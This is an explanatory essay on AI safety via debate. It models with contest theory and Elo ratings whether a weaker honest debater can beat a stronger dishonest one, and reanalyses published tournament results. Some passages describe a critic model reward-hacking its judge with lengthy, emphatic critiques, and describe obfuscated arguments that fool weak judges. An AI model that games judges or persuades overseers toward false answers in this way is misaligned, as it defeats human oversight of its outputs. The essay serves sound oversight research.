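# Does adversarial oversight still find the truth when the dishonest side is stronger?

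## Debate as a way to check AI systems, and what it means for one side to be stronger

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are more capable than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. The winner of each debate earns the reward, so if true answers win more often than false ones, training should push the systems towards honesty. Most work since then has given both sides equal strength. It is much less clear what happens when the side with the false answer argues better.

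### The supervision problem

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when people cannot tell true from false, RLHF teaches a model only to sound truthful. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes as the question of whether a limited overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system.

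Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering harder and harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, people cannot judge an answer unaided, though they might manage if someone pointed out its flaws. But that critic may be mistaken or lying, so someone has to find flaws in the criticism, and so on. This leads to debate, in which two opponents argue until the judge can decide.

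### One debate, step by step

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then the judge reads everything and names a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and leaves out everything else that could be said about Bali. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where the best move depends on an enormous tree of continuations, yet one game between strong players is decent evidence about which move is best. The comparison holds only if both players are strong, because the result of a game between a master and a beginner mostly reflects the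 difference in their skill.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes transcripts of debates between large language models (LLMs). One debate illustrates the whole setup. The question is who Teena is in a science-fiction story and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both debaters can read the story, but the human judge sees only what they write, including quotations that software checks word for word against the text. The experimenters assign Debater A the correct answer, that Teena is Eddie's friend and neighbour and joins him on a prospecting hike where they find no radioactivity but eat lunch together. Debater B has to argue for the wrong answer, that Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike.

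The debate has three rounds, and in each round the debaters write simultaneously, with at most 150 words per argument. In round one, A quotes a line about having "hiked and searched most of the forenoon" and another about sandwiches. B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile. A reader without the story has little basis for choosing between them. In round two, A settles the question by pointing out that the talk about isotopes happens later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B insists that the hike is also a lesson and quotes more of Eddie's physics. In round three, A repeats the point about timing, and B claims instead that Teena keeps learning throughout the story, which is not what B's answer asserts. The judge reads the transcript, remarks that the isotope conversation seems to take place at dinner,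 and gives A's answer an 85% probability of being correct.

Had A missed the dinner scene, the judge could not have found it.

### Consultancy

Researchers measure what the second debater adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the expert knows the truth, may be misleading the judge, and has no opponent to point this out. In their experiment, which used people as debaters and judges, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found a similar gap for human judges, 88% against 78%. They also found that more persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters, matched against copies of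 themselves, made them more accurate.

Beating consultancy is a fairly low bar for debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for a falsehood in half of all cases, and they also compare debate with a judge who answers alone. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) use a more telling comparison, "double consultancy", in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge reads two one-sided cases side by side, with no rebuttals. Any advantage debate has over this comes from refutation, which a weaker honest debater would do badly.

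### The central claim, and the assumption of equal debaters

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph and the judge does not. Alice truthfully says that a spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that there would then be green above or below it. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language companion to the paper, honest players tended to win informal games like this. The players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

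The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games. Both players ran the same search program with the same budget per move.

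How hard it is to lie depends on who is lying and who is checking. Irving and colleagues write that debate relies on the debaters being "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that the weaker one cannot expose. They considered this condition easy to meet through self-play, in which one model plays both sides with the same learned weights. Later papers mostly build the condition into their definition of debate. Michael and colleagues describe two "equally-capable" debaters, and Kenton and colleagues do much the same.

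Some evidence already suggests that the honest side's skill is the first part of debate to fail. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause of error was a weak case from the correct debater, usually a poor choice of quotations.

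The "dishonest" side is the debater arguing for the false answer, whatever that model "believes". In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters assign one side a false answer as a test, reasoning that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy to learn.

### Three gaps

In this literature, "strong" and "weak" models can refer to three different gaps. The first is between the two debaters. The second is the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, which is the reason for using debate. The third is a gap in information, where the debaters can see something the judge cannot.

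Experimenters often substitute the information gap for the ability gap because an information gap is easy to create. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Kenton and colleagues wanted a gap in ability itself, so they added tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge with no hidden text, and used judges weaker than the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hid nothing from the judges. They chose a debater that outscores its model judges on standard benchmarks, and recruited human judges with no expertise in the topics.

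| Study | Between the debaters | Debaters over judge, in ability | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People from one group of 19 | None by design: judges came from the same group | The story |
| Khan and colleagues (2024), accuracy tests with model judges | Copies of one model | None by design | The story |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), tasks without a hidden text | Copies of one model | From none to large | Nothing |
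| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Copies of one model | Non-expert people, or weaker models | Nothing |

The first column hardly changes because these studies vary how far the judge falls behind the debaters while keeping the debaters roughly equal. A result about "strong debaters and weak judges" is therefore not direct evidence about a strong liar facing a weak truth-teller. One debater could also be far stronger than the other even if the judge were at least as able as both.

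### How copies of one model become unequal

Two debaters with the same weights can still differ in strength, contrary to the hope expressed in the 2018 paper. The clearest example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play two roles, with a weaker model as judge. As "Alice" it solved a mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and Bob came to win on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play, because Bob can tailor the attack to Alice's solution, while Alice has to write a solution that withstands any attack. Even in the successful runs, Bob used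 bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. Bob's advantage helps the honest side when Alice's solution is wrong, but it works against the truth when the solution is right, because Bob is then the dishonest side.

Speaking order also matters in simpler settings. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that judges significantly favour the second speaker when debaters take turns.

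One side can also be stronger because it uses more computation. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes many candidate arguments and submits only the one that a scorer rates most persuasive. The research group Arcadia Alignment used this technique to set each side's effort separately, so that a proposer could pick from ten attempts while a critic running on the same weights got one. In its tests, extra sampling for the critic made almost no difference to how often the proposer's chosen solution was correct, so more computation does not always improve the outcome. Some protocols allow unequal computation by design. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one that lets one role use somewhat more computation than the other.

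Training can also favour one kind of argument. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF leaves models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which would give the honest side an initial advantage. But in a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models debating questions of opinion and morality persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they already believed. Although the study did not test factual questions, if the same holds for them, the dishonest side would have the advantage whenever the model is sincerely mistaken, because it would be defending the answer the model believes.

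Finally, the honest debater may have the harder task even when the two debaters are identical. Buhl and colleagues worry about truths that a system knows only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A good researcher's sense of which project will work out is like this, and it is hard to defend one step at a time. The converse problem is the obfuscated argument, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as a dishonest argument that is easy to produce and that the opponent cannot efficiently refute.

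### Putting a number on strength

Researchers usually measure debating strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each debater gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. In the form that Khan and colleagues use, if debaters 1 and 2 have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, then

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

If the two debaters have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If debater 1 leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and debater 1's chance of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). A 100-point lead gives about 64%. Only the difference between ratings matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The ratings also measure only how well debaters persuade a particular judge, so a debater who wins by bluster gains points just as fast as one who wins by being right.

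Khan and colleagues therefore gave each model two further ratings, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the incorrect answer. The difference between them measures how much arguing the correct answer helps that model. Suppose, to use an invented number, that this advantage is 100 points. In a debate between two copies of the model, the honest side would win 64% of the time. If the dishonest side had 100 points of extra skill, each side would win half the time, and if it had 400, the honest side would win about 15%. This calculation treats the advantage as fixed, but Khan and colleagues found that it grew as models became more persuasive, so the honest side's actual chances depend on how fast it grows.

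### Why economists' theory of contests fits

Economists use the word contest for any situation in which rivals put in effort or other resources to improve their chances of winning a prize. Lawsuits, lobbying and sports tournaments are standard examples. Debate has the same structure, since each side uses words, rounds and computation to win the verdict, and the loser can't recover them. A better case makes winning more likely but not certain, because judges make mistakes. A debate also needs a rule for choosing the winner. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) focus on which rule to use, because they expect the party in the right to generally have more and better arguments.

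Contest theory also covers how rivals behave when they find themselves ahead or behind, which a pure theory of argument leaves out. Irving and colleagues observe that a losing Go player starts a big, risky fight, and that a losing debater might turn to misleading claims for the same reason. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate in which players have incentives to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing.

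The fit isn't perfect. The organiser of a race mostly wants everyone to run hard, whereas the organiser of a debate wants the honest side to win without knowing which side that is. Language models also don't get tired or pay legal fees, so their effort has to be limited by a computing budget or by a penalty that developers write into the reward, like Google DeepMind's deduction for critiques that ran over the word limit. Where such limits exist, economists already have a formula for calculating a side's probability of winning from both sides' efforts and strengths. The Elo curve is closely related to it.

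## How strength and truth combine to decide who wins

That formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. In its simplest form, a contest works like a raffle: each side buys tickets with its effort, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. Economists call any rule that turns the rivals' efforts into a probability of winning a contest success function. The general version, which Fan, Kuang and Lu set out in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026), raises each effort to a power $r$ before taking shares. If the rivals spend $x_1$ and $x_2$, then

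$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r}.$$

In a debate, $r$ is the judge's sharpness, or how strongly the verdict responds to a difference in force between the two cases. At $r = 0$, each side has an even chance of winning. A case with twice the force of its rival has 2 to 1 odds of winning at $r = 1$ and 4 to 1 odds at $r = 2$.

Effort isn't all that counts in a debate, so the model needs two more numbers. The capability ratio $k$ is the dishonest side's persuasive output per unit of effort, divided by the honest side's. If $k = 3$, the dishonest debater is three times as persuasive for the same effort. The truth advantage $t$ is the factor by which being right multiplies the force of a case, with skill and effort held the same. If the honest side spends effort $e_H$ and the dishonest side spends $e_D$, the honest side wins with probability

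$$p = \frac{(t\,e_H)^r}{(t\,e_H)^r + (k\,e_D)^r}.$$

The honest side's own ability would multiply both terms and cancel, so it does not appear.

### How much each side spends

Suppose that winning is worth $V$ to either side and that each unit of effort costs one unit of the same currency. In training, the currency could be reward points, with a deduction for every extra word or candidate argument. The honest side picks the effort that maximises $pV - e_H$. More effort raises its chance of winning at the rate $r\,p(1-p)/e_H$, so it should keep going until the next unit brings in exactly what it costs:

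$$\frac{r\,p(1-p)}{e_H}\,V = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e_H = r\,V\,p(1-p).$$

The dishonest side faces the same calculation, because whatever one side gains in probability the other loses. Both therefore spend $rVp(1-p)$, however unequal they are. This is less odd than it looks: a 1% increase in effort moves the verdict by the same amount whichever side makes it. Since the two efforts are equal, they cancel, and the honest side's chance of winning is

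$$p = \frac{t^r}{t^r + k^r}.$$

Fan and colleagues derive the same equilibrium for rivals who differ in how burdensome they find effort. The two versions are interchangeable, since a debater who is three times as persuasive per word in effect bears a third of the burden for the same amount of persuasion.

With a prize of 100, $t = 2$, $k = 3$ and $r = 1$, both sides spend 24. The honest side's case then has a force of 48 against the dishonest side's 72, so the honest side wins 40% of the time and nets 16 on average. If it raised its effort to 30, it would win about 45% of the time but net only 15.5. If it cut back to 18, it would win a third of the time and net 15.3. It therefore has no reason to change, and the same check shows that the dishonest side doesn't either.

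The formula for $p$ also applies when the debaters don't choose how hard to try. If both fill the same word limit, their efforts are equal and cancel in the same way.

When the sides do choose, this equilibrium holds only as long as the weaker side's expected winnings cover its spending. With $r$ at 1 or below they always do. For sharper judges there is a ceiling, which Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, takes from earlier work by the economist Christian Ewerhart. The highest workable sharpness $\bar r$ solves

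$$\bar r = 1 + \omega^{\bar r},$$

where $\omega$ is the weaker side's strength as a fraction of the stronger side's. (Sahm's players differ in how much they value the prize, but the algebra is the same.) In a debate $\omega$ has to include the truth advantage, so with $t = 2$ and $k = 3$ it is 2/3 and the ceiling is about 1.54. With $k = 10$ the ceiling drops to about 1.16. Above the ceiling at least one side has to randomise its effort, and above $r = 2$ the contest plays out like an all-pay auction, in which the more forceful case wins for certain.

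### Truth has to outweigh skill

With $r = 1$ the formula reduces to $t/(t+k)$. As a made-up example, suppose that being right doubles the force of a case, so $t = 2$. The honest side then wins 67% of the time against an equal opponent, 50% against one twice as capable, 40% against one three times as capable, and 17% against one ten times as capable.

The honest side wins more than half of its debates only if $t$ is greater than $k$, however sharp the judge is. The claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie amounts to saying that $t$ is greater than 1. That is enough in self-play, where $k$ is assumed to be 1 and even a small truth advantage puts the honest side ahead, so the 2018 proposal didn't need to estimate the size of the advantage. The size matters against a stronger opponent because $k$ is then greater than 1, and $t$ has to exceed it.

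When the honest side wins less than half the time, the judge becomes unreliable. Training also rewards the false answer more often than the true one, because the reward goes to the winner.

Winning more than half of debates is also a modest goal. To win 90% before a judge with $r = 1$, the honest side needs $t$ to be nine times $k$. Being right would have to multiply the force of its case by 9 against an equal opponent, and by 27 against an opponent three times as capable.

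### Reading strength as rating points

The Elo formula has the same shape. Multiplying its top and bottom by $10^{E_1/400}$ gives

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{10^{E_1/400}}{10^{E_1/400} + 10^{E_2/400}},$$

which is again one side's share of total force. A factor of $f$ in persuasive force is therefore worth $400\,r\log_{10} f$ rating points. With $r = 1$, a factor of 2 is worth about 120 points and a factor of 3 about 191. This makes it possible to subtract where the contest formula divides. A truth advantage of 2 against a capability ratio of 3 is 120 points minus 191, which leaves the honest side about 70 points behind, and a 70-point deficit means winning 40% of the time.

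Ratings alone don't determine $t$ and $k$, because win rates depend on $t$, $k$ and $r$ only through $(t/k)^r$. A truth advantage of 120 points could mean that being right doubles the force of a case before a judge with $r = 1$, or quadruples it before a judge with $r = 0.5$. Ratings from one judge therefore don't carry over to another unless the two are equally sharp. If a new judge produces a larger truth advantage in points, researchers can check whether the skill gaps between debaters have grown in the same proportion. If they have, the new judge is sharper, and the honest side's position relative to a stronger opponent is no better than before.

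### A sharper judge helps whichever side is ahead

In the model, a more discerning judge favours the truth only when the honest side has the stronger case, counting both skill and truth. The percentages below are calculated directly from the formula.

| Truth advantage $t$ | Capability ratio $k$ | Honest side wins, $r = 0.5$ | Honest side wins, $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 59% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 55% | 60% |
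| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 31% | 17% |

Doubling the judge's sharpness raises the honest side's chance of winning from 55% to 60% when $t$ is 3 and $k$ is 2, but lowers it from 45% to 40% when $t$ is 2 and $k$ is 3.

Economists often call $r$ the accuracy of a contest, as Wang (2010) does in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*. The term suits sport, where the organiser wants the better athlete to win. Sahm's examples of ways to adjust $r$ include changing the number of jurors in a trial or the size of the ball in table tennis. The stronger player's chance of winning rises with $r$ until $r$ reaches 2 and then levels off, so Sahm advises anyone who wants the stronger player to win to set $r$ at 2 or more. For a debate, this is good advice only if $t$ exceeds $k$, and is otherwise terrible. Organisers who mainly want effort should instead choose a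 lower $r$ the more unequal the players are.

A judge can be better in two ways. One is to read both cases more attentively, which makes the judge respond more to any difference in their strength and so raises $r$. The other is to have a way of catching falsehoods, which raises $t$. The quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' experiment raised $t$ by removing a tool that mostly helps a liar. Raising $t$ helps the honest side at every value of $k$.

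A developer will rarely know which side is ahead on a given question. Suppose that $t = 3$ and $k = 2$ on four questions in five, and $t = 2$ and $k = 3$ on the fifth. Raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1 then increases the judge's overall accuracy from 53% to 56%, but lowers accuracy on the unfavourable questions from 45% to 40%. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss this decline.

### Would a judge's verdict follow this formula?

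Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derived Tullock's formula from the reasoning of a judge who weighs evidence. Their derivation gives a reason to think that persuasion works this way, which the formula's convenience alone does not. They describe a trial with a plaintiff and a defendant, but the same steps apply to debate.

Each side spends resources and comes back with evidence of a certain strength, $v_H$ for the honest side and $v_D$ for the dishonest side. The judge looks at the ratio of the two, raises it to a power, and uses the result to update a prior belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If $\pi$ is the probability the judge gave to the true answer beforehand, and $b$ is any bias in how the judge weighs the two sides' evidence, then the judge's odds on the true answer become

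$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times b \times \left(\frac{v_H}{v_D}\right)^r.$$

The power $r$ is again the sharpness. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend using a power by citing experiments in which people's perception of the brightness of a light, the loudness of a sound or the intensity of an opinion follows a power law. These experiments on people don't show whether a language model acting as judge would respond in the same way.

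For the same spending, the side in the right usually finds stronger evidence, and the truth advantage $t$ is the ratio of its evidence's strength to the other side's. If the judge is undecided and unbiased and both sides spend equally, the contest formula gives odds of $(t/k)^r$ on the true answer. Skaperdas and Vaidya concede that truth doesn't always help. For example, people made ill by asbestos struggle to prove that it was the cause. In a debate, a case like that would have a $t$ below 1, and the honest side could lose even to an equally strong opponent.

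The formula gives the probability of winning directly if the judge decides at random in proportion to belief, naming the true answer 40% of the time after concluding that it is 40% likely. Real judges usually pick whichever answer seems more likely. If the debaters know such a judge's prior exactly, the judge is perfectly predictable and the contest becomes the all-pay auction. If they don't know the prior and consider every value equally likely, the smooth formula returns. The randomness in the outcome then comes from what the debaters don't know about the judge. A model that trains against the same judge for thousands of debates will learn much of this, so the effective sharpness of the contest should rise, making the true answer less likely to win if $k$ exceeds $t$.

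The judge in this derivation also takes evidence at face value, without considering how much either side spent or how skilled it is. Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge that such a judge can be misled, since the side that spends more may not be the one with the truth. They consider this a reasonable approximation of how audiences behave, at least compared with the opposite extreme of an audience that sees through everyone's strategy. The formula does not account for a judge who knows $k$ and could therefore discount the stronger side's case.

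### What the judge already knows

In Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula, the power $r$ does not apply to the judge's prior belief, which has a large effect on the outcome. With $t = 2$, $k = 3$ and $r = 1$, a judge who starts out 60% confident in the true answer raises the honest side's chances from 40% to 50%, cancelling the opponent's net advantage. A judge who starts out 40% confident lowers them to 31%.

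An older model of trials treats truth itself like this. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, made success in court depend on the defendant's true degree of fault and on the effort of both parties. They wanted to know when a trial delivers justice, by which they meant that the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault. Their answer was that it depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, restate their formula as

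$$P(\text{plaintiff wins}) = \frac{F x^r}{F x^r + (1-F)\,y^r},$$

where $F$ is the fault, between 0 and 1, and $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' efforts. If the efforts are equal, the plaintiff wins with probability $F$.

Here the exponent $r$ applies to effort but not to truth. In a debate with unequal sides, the honest side would then win more than half the time if $t$ exceeds $k^r$, rather than if $t$ exceeds $k$. With $t = 2$ and $k = 3$, the honest side wins 40% of the time under a judge with $r = 1$, but 54% under a judge with $r = 0.5$. In this case, making the judge less responsive to argument is enough to put the honest side ahead.

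Which condition applies depends on how the judge learns the truth. If the judge learns it only through what the debaters write, a judge who is less moved by good arguments will also be less moved by true ones, and $t$ belongs inside the power. If the judge can partly assess the answer independently, through background knowledge or a calculation that can be checked, the part of $t$ that comes from this assessment belongs outside the power, and making the judge less responsive to argument protects it. Debate is meant for questions that judges can do little to assess independently, so it is safer to assume the less favourable condition, with $t$ inside the power.

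### Can enough skill always beat the truth?

In the ratio formula, the honest side's chances go to zero as $k$ grows, whatever the value of $t$. Osório and Luppi think this is wrong for litigation, where even unlimited effort may not rescue a bad case. They also point out that when the loser must pay both sides' costs, the formula implies, under the usual assumptions, that spending would escalate until no case was worth bringing. Yet cases do reach court under that rule.

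In their alternative, only part of each side's argument is sound, and the opponent can exploit the rest. Let $a$ be the sound fraction of the honest side's argument and $c$ the sound fraction of the dishonest side's. If the honest side produces argument of volume $x$ and the dishonest side volume $y$, then

$$p = \frac{a\,x + (1-c)\,y}{x + y}.$$

This fits debate well, because refuting a lie means using its weak points. It also keeps $p$ between $1-c$ and $a$. Suppose 90% of the honest argument is sound and 60% of the dishonest one is. At equal volume, the honest side wins 65% of the time. If the dishonest side produces ten times as much, the honest side still wins about 45% of the time, and more dishonest output can't push that below 40%. A ratio formula with $r = 1$ that starts from the same 65% gives the honest side a 16% chance at the same tenfold disadvantage.

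The protection depends on Osório and Luppi's stated assumption that the strength of an argument is "intrinsic and immutable". But a more capable debater may well produce lies with fewer exploitable flaws, and as $c$ approaches 1 the lower limit falls to zero. An obfuscated argument is the extreme case. The formula also assumes that the honest side sees the opponent's weak points, which a weak honest debater may miss. The truth is therefore safer the more a liar's extra strength goes into volume rather than polish.

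Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a second model of evidence, which limits the advantage of strength in a different way. Each side finds either one convincing item or nothing, and resources raise its chance of finding one. This resembles the debate about Teena, where much depended on whether the honest debater noticed the dinner scene. Suppose a lone piece of evidence moves an undecided judge to 90%, and two opposing pieces cancel out. If the dishonest side always finds something and the honest side does so 80% of the time, the honest side wins 42% of debates. If the honest side never finds anything, it still wins 10%. The outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' chances of finding evidence, so an opponent who already finds something every time gains nothing from getting stronger. In *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (2015), Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya show that in one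 version of this model, a side's best level of effort does not depend on its rival's effort.

### What the model leaves out

All of these formulas reduce a debate to one level of effort per side. Real debates have rounds, and a good rebuttal responds to what the opponent just wrote. Hirshleifer and Osborne work out a version in which one side commits to its effort before the other, but it also leaves out the content of the arguments. A debater who could answer every point would do better than the formulas imply, and one who misses the decisive point would do worse.

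The assumption that both sides calculate their best effort is also doubtful, at least for people. In the equilibrium above, both sides put in less effort as the gap between them widens. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, tested this kind of prediction on 4,776 professional darts matches, where the draw pairs players of different skill partly at random and neither player can interfere with the other's throws. Weaker players did perform worse as the gap grew, but stronger players performed slightly better, so they won more often than the difference in skill alone would suggest. Brox and Goller suggest that stronger players may play worse under the pressure of a close match or fear the embarrassment of losing to a much weaker opponent. Neither explanation applies easily to a language model, but if debaters behaved like darts players, the formula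 would overstate the honest side's chances against a stronger opponent.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that both sides value winning equally. If the honest side valued winning twice as much as its opponent, it would spend twice as much, which would have the same effect on its chances as doubling $t$. Developers control the rewards in training, but they can't offer the honest side a larger one because they don't know which side is honest.

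The most testable assumption is that $t$ and $k$ are separate, fixed numbers. Khan and colleagues found that the benefit of arguing for the correct answer grew with a model's persuasiveness, so $t$ depends on who is debating. The result of an unequal debate depends on how well the weaker model argues for the truth compared with how well the stronger one argues for a falsehood. A match between two copies of the same model cannot measure that.

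## Measured win rates when debaters differ in strength

Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring how often an honest debater beats a stronger dishonest one. Besides debates between copies of one model, they ran a tournament between different models. The results give a rough idea of how much arguing for the truth helped a debater, and how large a gap in skill that advantage could offset.

### A tournament of 20 debaters

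The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues kept only hard questions about science-fiction stories. Every reader with unlimited time answered these correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds with the story did. The false answer in each debate was the one readers had picked as most tempting.

The 20 debaters were versions of four language models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some versions used best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 candidates per argument. Others revised their drafts after a critic model commented on them. All had the same word limit.

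The tournament followed the Swiss system used in chess, which pairs players who have similar scores. Its four rounds produced 40 matches, each on 291 questions. The two debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers, so each defended the correct answer once. GPT-4-Turbo judged every transcript with the answers in both orders, because model judges tend to favour the answer in a certain position.

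The underlying model affected a debater's rating more than any of the sampling methods did. In the same tournament, more persuasive models gained more from arguing for the correct answer.

### Why the headline accuracy applies only to equals

Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76% in separate debates where GPT-4-Turbo, choosing each argument from 16 candidates, faced a copy of itself. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy as accuracy in such self-play matches, in line with the original proposal.

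Copies of the same model are equally skilled, so these percentages measure only the advantage of arguing for the true answer. By the Elo formula, a 76% win rate corresponds to a 200-point rating advantage and 88% to about 346 points. If judge sharpness $r$ is 1, being right multiplied the force of GPT-4-Turbo's case by about 3 with the model judge and by about 7 with human judges.

The paper's main finding, that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges, applies when both sides improve together. If only the dishonest side improves, the honest side needs the advantage it already has from arguing for the truth to outweigh the difference in persuasiveness.

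### A weak honest debater against a strong dishonest one

Khan and colleagues plotted the separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers but listed only the match results, each averaged over the two ways of assigning the answers to the debaters. Near-identical debaters score close to 50%, as expected with such an average. The average doesn't show how often the weaker debater won when it was honest, but it does put an upper limit on that rate.

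In one match, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8 candidates per argument won 18.1% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with 32. GPT-3.5-Turbo argued for the true answer in half of the debates, so even if all its wins came from that half, it won at most 36.2% of them. The stronger debater therefore won at least 63.8% of the debates in which it argued for the false answer, with a sampling error of about 3 points.

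Estimating the actual figure requires the Elo curve, which seems to fit lopsided matches reasonably well. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 candidates had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 had −60. A gap of 201 points predicts that the weaker one wins 24% of debates overall. Close relatives of these two debaters met in the match just described, and the weaker one won 25% on average across the same judges. (This is a weak test, since the ratings were themselves fitted to the tournament's matches.)

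Let $D$ be the gap in skill and $T$ the truth advantage, both in rating points. The weaker debater's overall win rate is the average of its chances with the true answer and with the false one:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+10^{(D-T)/400}}+\frac{1}{1+10^{(D+T)/400}}\right].$$

$T$ is the average of the two models' truth advantages, because the weak model gains from having the true answer and the strong model loses from having the false one. GPT-4-Turbo's advantage was about 200 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was presumably smaller, since less persuasive models gained less from being right. $T$ should therefore lie between 100 and 200. Setting the formula equal to 18.1% gives a skill gap of between 280 and 333 points. With $r = 1$, $k$ was between 5 and 7 and $t$ was between 1.8 and 3.2.

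The same calculation for five of the matches, all judged by GPT-4-Turbo, gives these results:

| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Weaker side's recorded wins | Ceiling when honest | Estimate when honest, $T$ = 100 | Estimate when honest, $T$ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 candidate | Claude 2.1, revised after critiques | 13.5% | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 18.1% | 36% | 26% | 32% |
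| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 candidate | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 22.6% | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 4, revised after critiques | 27.5% | 55% | 38% | 47% |
| Claude 2.1, 1 candidate | GPT-4-Turbo, 1 candidate | 41.8% | 84% | 55% | 67% |

In the last row, the honest side probably wins more often than it loses, even though its opponent is the better debater. In the other rows, it probably loses more often than it wins. The break-even point depends on the truth advantage, $T$. With an advantage of 100 points, the weaker honest side wins less than 50% of the time once the stronger debater wins more than about 63% of their debates overall. With 200 points, the threshold is about 70%.

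The third row is the most worrying for self-play, because both debaters have the same weights. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of writing one let the dishonest copy overcome the advantage of arguing for the truth. Stronger models may be less vulnerable to this. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 candidates beat the same model choosing from 4 in only 53% of debates, a gap much smaller than a truth advantage of 200 points.

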